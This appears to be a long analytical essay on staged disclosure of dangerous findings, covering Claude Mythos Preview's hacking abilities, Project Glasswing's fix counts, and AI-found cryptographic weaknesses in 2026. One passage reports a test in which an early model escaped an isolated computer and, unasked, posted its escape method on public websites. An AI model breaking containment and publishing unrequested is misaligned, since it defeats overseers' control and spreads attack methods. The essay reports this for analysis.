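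Flake (2008), in *DNS Speculation*, supported the rest of Kaminsky's plan but objected to the silence about the DNS flaw for a related reason. He thought the silence gave people only "a false perception of having time". If an ordinary researcher would need four days to work out the secret, a skilled criminal with money at stake might need one, while defenders who had been promised a month would think they were safe. Without public guessing, nobody would find out how weak the secret was. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, later said that the first person to find the flaw independently had needed about two days. But CERT confirmed the first attacks only after the details were public, so criminals were probably slower than Flake feared, unless their attacks went unnoticed.

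To be useful, a secret has to last for a good part of the time that defenders need. Thirteen days was long enough for many people to install a DNS patch. But Google expects its own move to post-quantum cryptography to take until 2029, so a two-month delay covered only about a twentieth of that time. Gidney now thinks that the benefits of withholding such circuits are negligible and that researchers "should just publish openly". He is probably right about these circuits, because the secret was short-lived and no attacker could have used it yet. His argument is weaker for a software flaw that a company can fix next week.

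### Does a partial account cause more alarm?

People who hear that something is dangerous, but not how or how much, may imagine the worst. When Fouchier announced his result at a conference in 2011, he called it "very bad news", and the press later quoted him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes the alarmed headlines that followed, months before the public could read Fouchier's paper. The Mythos leak also alarmed investors, who sold security shares without seeing any test scores. Full detail lets experts correct exaggerations, though it doesn't always calm people.

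Staging can also falsely reassure people. If a finder announces a problem and nothing happens, people may decide it was never serious and take the next warning less seriously. Research on tornado warnings offers some of the best evidence about this false-alarm effect, because about three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties across areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12% to 29% more people.

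Other studies found little or no effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether that person took shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied responses in the Carolinas to two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first, Bertha, hit North Carolina, so it was a false alarm only for South Carolina. Few people gave the false alarm as a reason for staying when the second storm came. Surveys rely on self-reports. Simmons and Sutter avoided that problem by counting deaths, but areas with more false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

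It is therefore uncertain whether false alarms make people ignore warnings, and the evidence may not carry over to AI. People know within the hour whether a tornado warning was false, but with GPT-2, nobody could tell whether the danger had been imaginary or the caution had worked. A finder can reduce this problem by including a commitment with the warning and setting a date for revealing the report. People can then judge the warning by its evidence, even if the harm never comes.

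## Claude Mythos Preview: a dangerous capability disclosed in steps

Anthropic combined several of these methods when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, less than two weeks after the leak. It disclosed the model's skill at hacking immediately but did not release the model to the public. The model had already found flaws in other people's software, and Anthropic planned to publish these one at a time, after the software's makers had had time to fix them.

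### What Anthropic released, and to whom

Senior US officials learned about the model before the public did, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic published a 244-page system card, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first for a model it wasn't selling. In one test described there, researchers told an early version to try to break out of an isolated computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

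Selected defenders got the model itself through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, said other companies would have similar models in 6 to 18 months, which would leave the defenders only a short head start.

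*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a few flaws in detail because the software's makers had already fixed them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic found it in a search of about 1,000 runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

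Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, so Anthropic withheld details of the rest. It published 15 cryptographic commitments, but these covered about a dozen flaws and attacks, not the thousands it claimed to have found.

In May, Anthropic started a public ledger with a commitment for every flaw it had reported or planned to report. It had 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a commitment, even if it withdraws the finding, so readers can count the failures.

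Anthropic promised to publish each withheld report within 135 days of telling the maker about the flaw. That gives the maker 90 days to fix it, as at Project Zero, and users about 45 more to install the fix. The 135 days start only when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a flaw it has found but not reported has no deadline. In November, most of the possible flaws on its list had not been reported.

### The evidence in April

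In the most striking comparison, Anthropic tested how often Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. Opus 4.6 had earlier found these flaws in part of Firefox. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Chance can't explain a gap that large. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. The 181 successes also came from repeated attempts on the same set of flaws, so they weren't 181 separate ways into Firefox.

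In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, roughly twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also reached the highest step by taking full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third step. These results suggest that the new model was somewhat better at finding flaws and much better at exploiting them.

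The claim to have found thousands of severe flaws was largely an extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. If the 198 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement would probably be between about 84% and 93%, but Anthropic sent its most severe findings for review first, so they may not have been typical.

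Later checks were less favorable. In May, Anthropic's first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared the model's ratings with those of maintainers, the programmers (often volunteers) who look after open-source software.

| | Who checked | Result |
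|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors | Agreed exactly with 89% of the model's ratings |
| May | Mostly outside security firms | Confirmed 62% of its high or critical ratings |
| September | Maintainers | Rated 51% of flaws high or critical, where the model had rated 91.5% that way |

The three groups checked different sets of flaws, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But even among the findings that the firms accepted as real in May, only 69% were severe. The original claim still partly holds, because the model had rated 6,202 open-source findings as severe, and at the May rate nearly 3,900 of them would be.

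### What was missing

In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown only "a highlight reel". The main omission was how often the model raised false alarms. The 89% figure measured agreement about severity on reports that had already passed Anthropic's filters, so it is weak evidence about the model's raw output.

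Suppose a model examines 10,000 files, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. It finds 90 of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the other files, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. The company could still publish the best of the 90 real flaws, and they would look as impressive as those from a model that never raised a false alarm. The false alarms matter because skilled people have to check every alarm, and an attacker without those skills would get much less from a model that raises so many false ones.

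Most of the flaws Anthropic described were memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 such flaws found by Opus 4.6, all of them were real. Many other flaws, such as mistakes in checking who a user is, have no equally reliable test.

Schneier and Lie also made a mistake, writing that Mythos Preview had found the Firefox flaws itself and turned them into 181 "usable attacks". They pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models. Aisle's result is evidence about finding flaws, and Schneier accepted in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that turning a flaw into an attack is a different skill. In the same piece, he called the launch "very much a PR play" but thought the people panicking were right about the underlying problem.

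### How far ahead was the model?

Anthropic published better measurements of exploit-writing in May. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, reported three tests.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Run any chosen code by exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser engine | 21 flaws | 0 for every other model using the same software |
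| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws, with two hours for each | 157 flaws | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated money from 12 faulty blockchain contracts | $35 million | About $20 million for the next best model tested |

ExploitBench is the strongest evidence of the three. Its designers were mostly academics, a computer scored the results, and the browser engine's main security barrier was switched on. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the designers checked the transcripts. One other model exploited two of the 41 flaws, but only with its own special software. ExploitGym was easier in one respect, because security protections were off in the main comparison. The SCONE-bench result is much less precise because it covers only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can greatly change the total.

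Epoch AI drew on the first two tests in its June review. The review estimated a 7-month lead over the trend, mostly from benchmarks that measure exploit-writing, and was much less certain about flaw-finding. At 21 large organisations, newly catalogued severe flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and searching harder usually turns up more flaws even if the model is no better.

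The review also examined curl, a data transfer tool whose code other AI scanners had already searched thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one turned out to be a security flaw, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that GPT-5.5's launch hadn't caused a catastrophe. Some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead of the trend. A few weeks without a catastrophe after its release are also poor evidence about a stronger model, especially since attackers need time to adopt new tools.

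The evidence on exploits was good enough to justify holding the model back temporarily. Anthropic lost some sales and users without access were inconvenienced, but the company could reverse the decision at any time. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. This claim was too strong, because nobody had compared the models on equal budgets.

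### Counting the fixes

Nine days after the launch, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck could trace only one entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to Project Glasswing. This was weak evidence against Anthropic, because its deadlines allowed it to keep flaws secret for months. A low count in November would be stronger evidence. Anyone who took the early count as proof that the model was harmless was falsely reassured.

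By then, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) could compare the 37,966 findings Anthropic reported with the 217 its ledger marked as fixed. However, the dashboard that accompanies the ledger gives a total of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026), and Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck used the lower figure. The success rate also depends on what the fixes are divided by.

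| Fixes | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 possible flaws | 0.6% |
| 629 on the dashboard | 37,966 possible flaws | 1.7% |
| 629 on the dashboard | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

The last row is the fairest measure of maintainers' progress, since they can't fix a flaw nobody has told them about. Many maintainers probably still had time left, because more than half of the reported flaws were added to the ledger after early September. But 12% is low and no better than in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said then that it expected many more fixes soon.

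VulnCheck misread some of the other figures. It wrote that Anthropic had recorded only 15 new fixes since September, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629, so the ledger may record fixes late. VulnCheck also read a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings, so the jump isn't evidence of that. But duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, which suggests that the figure of 37,966 is too high. In September, Garrity had found that maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence that other people were finding them.

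By November, Schneier's question about false alarms also had a partial answer. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, only about 17% of the total, and accepted 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic had given them the more severe findings first, and the 94.2% includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing.

Curl's experience was much worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor flaws and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Anthropic had begun sending some maintainers unreviewed findings at their request, and if curl's reports were among these, they are closer to the model's raw output. But curl isn't typical. People have searched it so thoroughly that few real flaws are left,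 so a larger share of the reports will be false alarms.

The main obstacle was the time people need to check and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company had a list of more than 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review only about 6,000. Between September and November, its list grew by nearly 12,000 and the ledger by about 4,600, so the backlog was increasing. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

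Organisations that searched their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Cornelißen notes that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, so VulnCheck's count understates what the project achieved. Staged disclosure worked best where those warned early had the staff to act. Volunteers maintaining open-source software got a long list of problems and little extra time to fix them.

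VulnCheck argued that the danger had been exaggerated because attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The low number might also mean that telling the software makers first had worked. As with GPT-2, we can't tell from a lack of harm whether the alarm was false or the precaution succeeded. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells data about software flaws.

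### The official response

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them, according to Digital Watch. British financial regulators began urgent talks with the country's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles would meet Amodei to discuss the model.

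In May the administration considered a much stronger step. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on May 6 that officials were studying an order that would require such models to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The FDA approves medicines in the United States. Wiles backed away from the idea that evening, according to Bailey (2026) in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*. Later that month, David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped persuade President Trump not to sign an order creating a government testing system, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The order Trump issued in June set up only a voluntary process.

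Warning the banks was proportionate, because a meeting takes little effort and banks need time to prepare. Requiring drug-style approval would have been an overreaction, because the evidence concerned one skill of one model, which its maker had already withheld, while the rule could have delayed many other models. Tests also can't prove a model safe, since a model that passes every test may still fail later. Bailey adds that the FDA deals with stable, well-understood products, while AI models can behave differently in tests and in use. The White House dropped the idea within hours, so the overreaction in May never became policy.

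The government was also late. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order requiring companies to share safety test results before releasing new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials then spent a year dismissing safety concerns. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, and the earlier Opus 4.6 had found about 500 unknown flaws. An official who had followed this trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview within a year or so. Bailey blames part of the surprise on the Pentagon labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which made it harder for the company to keep the government informed.

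Being late probably contributed to the overreaction. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that officials without a prepared response may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. It treats Mythos as a fairly easy case, because a few weeks' warning might be enough for software companies to fix their flaws, while defences against a biological threat take far longer to build. The November figures suggest that even software flaws can take much longer than a few weeks to fix when volunteers have to do the work.

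The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 120 companies instead of 50. According to Platformer, it cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power. The security argument has some merit. If each company had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be 22% with 50 companies and 45% with 120. But the 70 extra companies would also have used the model to find and fix flaws. Delaying their access made sense only if the secret was otherwise well protected and they had little to fix, and there is reason to doubt the first condition.

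### Leaks, gaps and sales

Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a small group in a private online chat, including one person who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information that hackers had earlier stolen from another company. The group apparently used the model regularly but not for attacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

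David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence. One breach by curious users shows that the restrictions were weaker than Anthropic had intended, but not that hostile governments had the model. Defenders would still have been unwise to assume that they didn't.

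Unequal access was a problem even if the restrictions held. Schneier and Lie thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but the first 50 organisations had little expertise in medical devices, industrial equipment or the systems of small banks. The model may be weaker on this unfamiliar software when working alone, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that. Schneier and Lie wanted Anthropic to extend access to academics and specialists in these areas. They also objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first.

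Anthropic was also selling the model. Once the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI had by then restricted a hacking model of its own. A commercial motive is a good reason to give more weight to results that outsiders have checked, though it doesn't make a claim false. Those checks gave good support to Anthropic's claims about exploits but much less to its early severity ratings.

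*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme in June. Since October, security professionals anywhere in the industry have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to the company's strongest models. This may help the smaller defenders that the first round left out, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

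## Cryptographic weaknesses in 2026: full, partial and withheld disclosure

Most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were mistakes in particular programs, which their makers could correct. In 2026 AI models also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography. A patch can't fix these weaknesses, so everyone who relies on a weak method has to switch to a different one. Anthropic published one such finding in July and another, with an outside review, on November 30. A third set of findings, by Anthropic and OpenAI, was still almost entirely secret in early December, when the US government used it as a reason to tell organisations to replace their encryption faster.

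### What public-key cryptography protects

Cryptography protects bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and electrical grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In such systems, public-key methods let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key while others listen, and let the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone can check who sent it. Someone who broke a key-agreement method could read private traffic, and someone who broke a signature method could pose as a bank or send out a malicious software update that looked genuine.

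Each method relies on a mathematical problem that is very hard to solve without the private key. Steven Bellovin gives a short history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). RSA, which dates from 1978, probably depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic curve methods came later and need much shorter keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, urged people to switch to them in 2005. Ten years later it advised those who hadn't switched to save their money and wait for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

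Cryptographers measure the strength of a method in bits. Breaking a method with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each bit lost halves the work. The table shows how long an imaginary machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need.

| Strength | Time to break |
|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10 trillion years |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years |
| 80 bits | 2 weeks |
| 64 bits | 18 seconds |

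Cryptographers often call a method "broken" as soon as someone finds an attack that needs less work than the method was designed to require. By that standard, an attack that lowers a method's strength from 128 bits to 100 is a break, even though nobody could carry it out. The public usually takes "broken" to mean that criminals can read their messages.

### Why replacement takes years

Both ends of a connection have to support a new cryptographic method before either can use it. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an older NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all the government's classified and military systems.

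*Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) describes some of the obstacles. Some devices check their own software updates with a method that can't be changed without replacing the circuit board. Signatures are especially awkward because a computer remains exposed as long as it trusts an old key, even after its owner has added a new one. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system of signatures for internet names, which the US government told its agencies to adopt by December 2009. NIST still finds federal domains without it.

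Waiting is risky even before an attack exists, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years and a practical attack is *z* years away, some of the data is at risk when

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 10 years and needs 5 years to switch. If the attack arrives in 12 years, the records it sends between the second and fifth years will still be sensitive when someone can read them. Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years, but that few people will care in 2101 about their old Amazon purchases.

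Governments had shortened their timetables before December. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Britain wants the main work on its most important systems finished by the start of 2031.

### HAWK: an attack on a method nobody used

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for an American post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For a method designed for 128 bits, halving the key strength would be the difference between the first and last rows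 of the table above.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (2026). They responded quickly to a new result, but they could check the mathematical attack themselves, and nobody had to replace any equipment.

Full disclosure was easy to justify here. No one used HAWK, so attackers gained nothing, and standard-setters learned about the weakness before they could build HAWK into the internet. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, NIST might have approved HAWK. This is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses experts have missed, but one success doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

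### The lattice papers

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers, with computer-checked proofs, about cryptographic methods that people do use. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA are both based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind that both standards use. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice methods.

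Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, explains that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best older attacks, which are themselves far beyond anyone's reach. It calls the scale of the new attack "galactic", and Bellovin jokes that the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.

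The result still matters because the new attack is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than exponentially as keys get longer. Such an attack can be slower than the old one at every key size people use and faster only at larger ones. In this invented example, the old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/4 steps for a key of size *n*, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³.

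| Key size *n* | Strength against old attack | Strength against new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 4,096 | 1,024 bits | 1,728 bits |
| 16,384 | 4,096 bits | 2,744 bits |

The new attack is the better one only when *n* exceeds about 9,000. Below that size, it doesn't make keys less secure. But lengthening keys in response to a future threat now adds much less protection than it did before.

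CIRG does, however, expect researchers to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will reduce the work needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer would break existing methods far more easily. It also advises choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and making systems easy to change. Anthropic wrote that it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

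NIST said on December 3 that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. On the same day it told organisations to speed up their planned switch to them. The two statements are consistent, because the new standards can be sound even if the older methods they replace are not.

Publishing the review with the papers seems to have helped. After days of rumours about a "bombshell", CyberScoop ran an article by Otto (2026) the day they came out, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, and its headline added "not a reason to worry". The headline writer could draw on expert judgement from outside the company, which investors lacked after the Mythos leak in March, when they had only Anthropic's own description.

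The disclosure in December gave outsiders much less to work with.

| | HAWK, July | Lattices, November | December findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the method in use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did the public get? | The attack | The attack, proofs and an expert review | A warning that weaknesses exist |
| Who could check it? | Anyone with the expertise | Anyone with the expertise | People the companies or governments briefed |

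### December 2 to December 6

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer, months before the public heard, about faster-than-expected progress on mathematics related to encryption. On November 30, the day the lattice papers were published, The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography. Chen feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the account relayed by int08h (2026) in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*.

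On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency wrote that "recent discoveries" by AI companies affect some cryptography in use and, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, posed "a significant threat". It did not identify the discoveries or the companies.

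The same day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement that sounded much calmer. After consulting the companies, they concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents.

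The press release and the joint statement don't contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the press release was for people whose secrets must last for decades. The joint statement denies only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so it doesn't rule out an immediate threat from a few rich attackers. Few readers would notice this, and the agencies didn't explain it.

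Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's advice. They urged everyone, not just the owners of classified systems whom the NSA had addressed, to move to NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible".

On Thursday, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the warning had a basis. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but said it posed no immediate threat. The centre also said the discovery concerned algorithms other than the lattice ones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Its chief executive, Richard Horne, still recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

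The New York Times reported the same day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted a small team working closely with it to do any further research.

No new official facts emerged on Friday, though cryptographers and bloggers published a good deal of analysis. On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement confirming that the government had been referring to their findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and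 were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

On Sunday, VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Reuters reported the same day that the NSA had already shut down the companies' cryptography research and was proposing rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. The companies' statement mentioned tighter security and restricted access, but no pause.

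### Guessing which method was weak

Within hours of the NSA's warning, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography software for the Go programming language, published an interpretation, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). The agency's list of methods for operators to look for included all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but did not include RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most web connections, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thought the attack must work on ordinary computers, since a new quantum attack would be no great threat without much better quantum computers, and the NSA hadn't mentioned any.

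Hurst read the same list with less confidence because the NSA's older guidance had already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same whatever the companies had found. Garrett (2026) similarly points out in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA usually recommends only one method of each kind, and that leaving out the others doesn't mean it considers them unsafe.

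The list is evidence that 256-bit curves were the problem only if the NSA was more likely to write it in that case than if something else was the problem. Suppose a reader began with a 30% suspicion of the curves. If the NSA would write such a list 95% of the time when the curves were the problem, and 80% of the time when something else was, the list should raise that suspicion only to about 34%. These figures are invented, but Hurst's objection is strong because the real chance of seeing such a list when something else was the problem is probably high.

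Other clues made Valsorda's guess more plausible. The NSA now accepted a widely available combination of ML-KEM and an older curve, which it had advised against, so it was clearly in a hurry. On December 3 Bruce Schneier added a note to his blog saying that a reliable source had told him P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken. He warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The claim is hard to weigh because the source is unnamed, but it was at least evidence from outside the NSA's list. If the source was right, P-256 has lost some of its 128 bits of security, and outsiders can't tell whether it has 120 left or 70.

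Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, knew more than Valsorda but could share less. He posted that the company had been "briefed on something" and called it "a big deal". He told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This advice was cautious and easy to follow, but it didn't match the NSA's guidance, which allowed RSA as a temporary substitute. Bellovin took this allowance as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. Prince may have known something worse, or he may just have been telling people to replace everything that a quantum computer could break. Cloudflare also sells security services and its shares rose after the warning, so Prince had something to gain.

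One rumour went well beyond these clues. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to solve the relevant problems as efficiently as quantum computers. If true, this would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Chen and another OpenAI researcher, Dan Roberts, denied the claim, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), which relays a CoinDesk report.

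The most extreme speculation is that AI has solved P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A practical method for solving all such problems quickly would break essentially all public-key cryptography, including the new standards. The official advice is strong evidence against such a method, because it would make no sense to hurry everyone towards ML-KEM if the same discovery broke it, and the companies said explicitly that it didn't. This argument doesn't apply to a purely theoretical proof, which might provide no usable method.

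Futurism covered the reaction in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) and ran another article titled "NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols". The second headline went further than the NSA, which had said only that the discoveries affected security. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on the same day that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

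### Bitcoin falls and security shares rise

Bitcoin uses elliptic curve signatures to prove that an owner has approved a payment, so the fear could be expected to lower its price. MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) reported a fall of more than 12% on Thursday morning. The drop reached 14% at its worst, according to Financial Times figures in Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*. The Rupture Brief and Ivanov's *Bitcoin rebounds 8.6% to $47,700, still down 21% on the week* (2026) give later prices.

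| Time | Approximate price | Change since Tuesday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, December 1, close | $59,600 | |
| Thursday, lowest | $51,000 | −14% |
| Thursday, later | $54,000 | −9% |
| Saturday, lowest | $41,000 | −31% |
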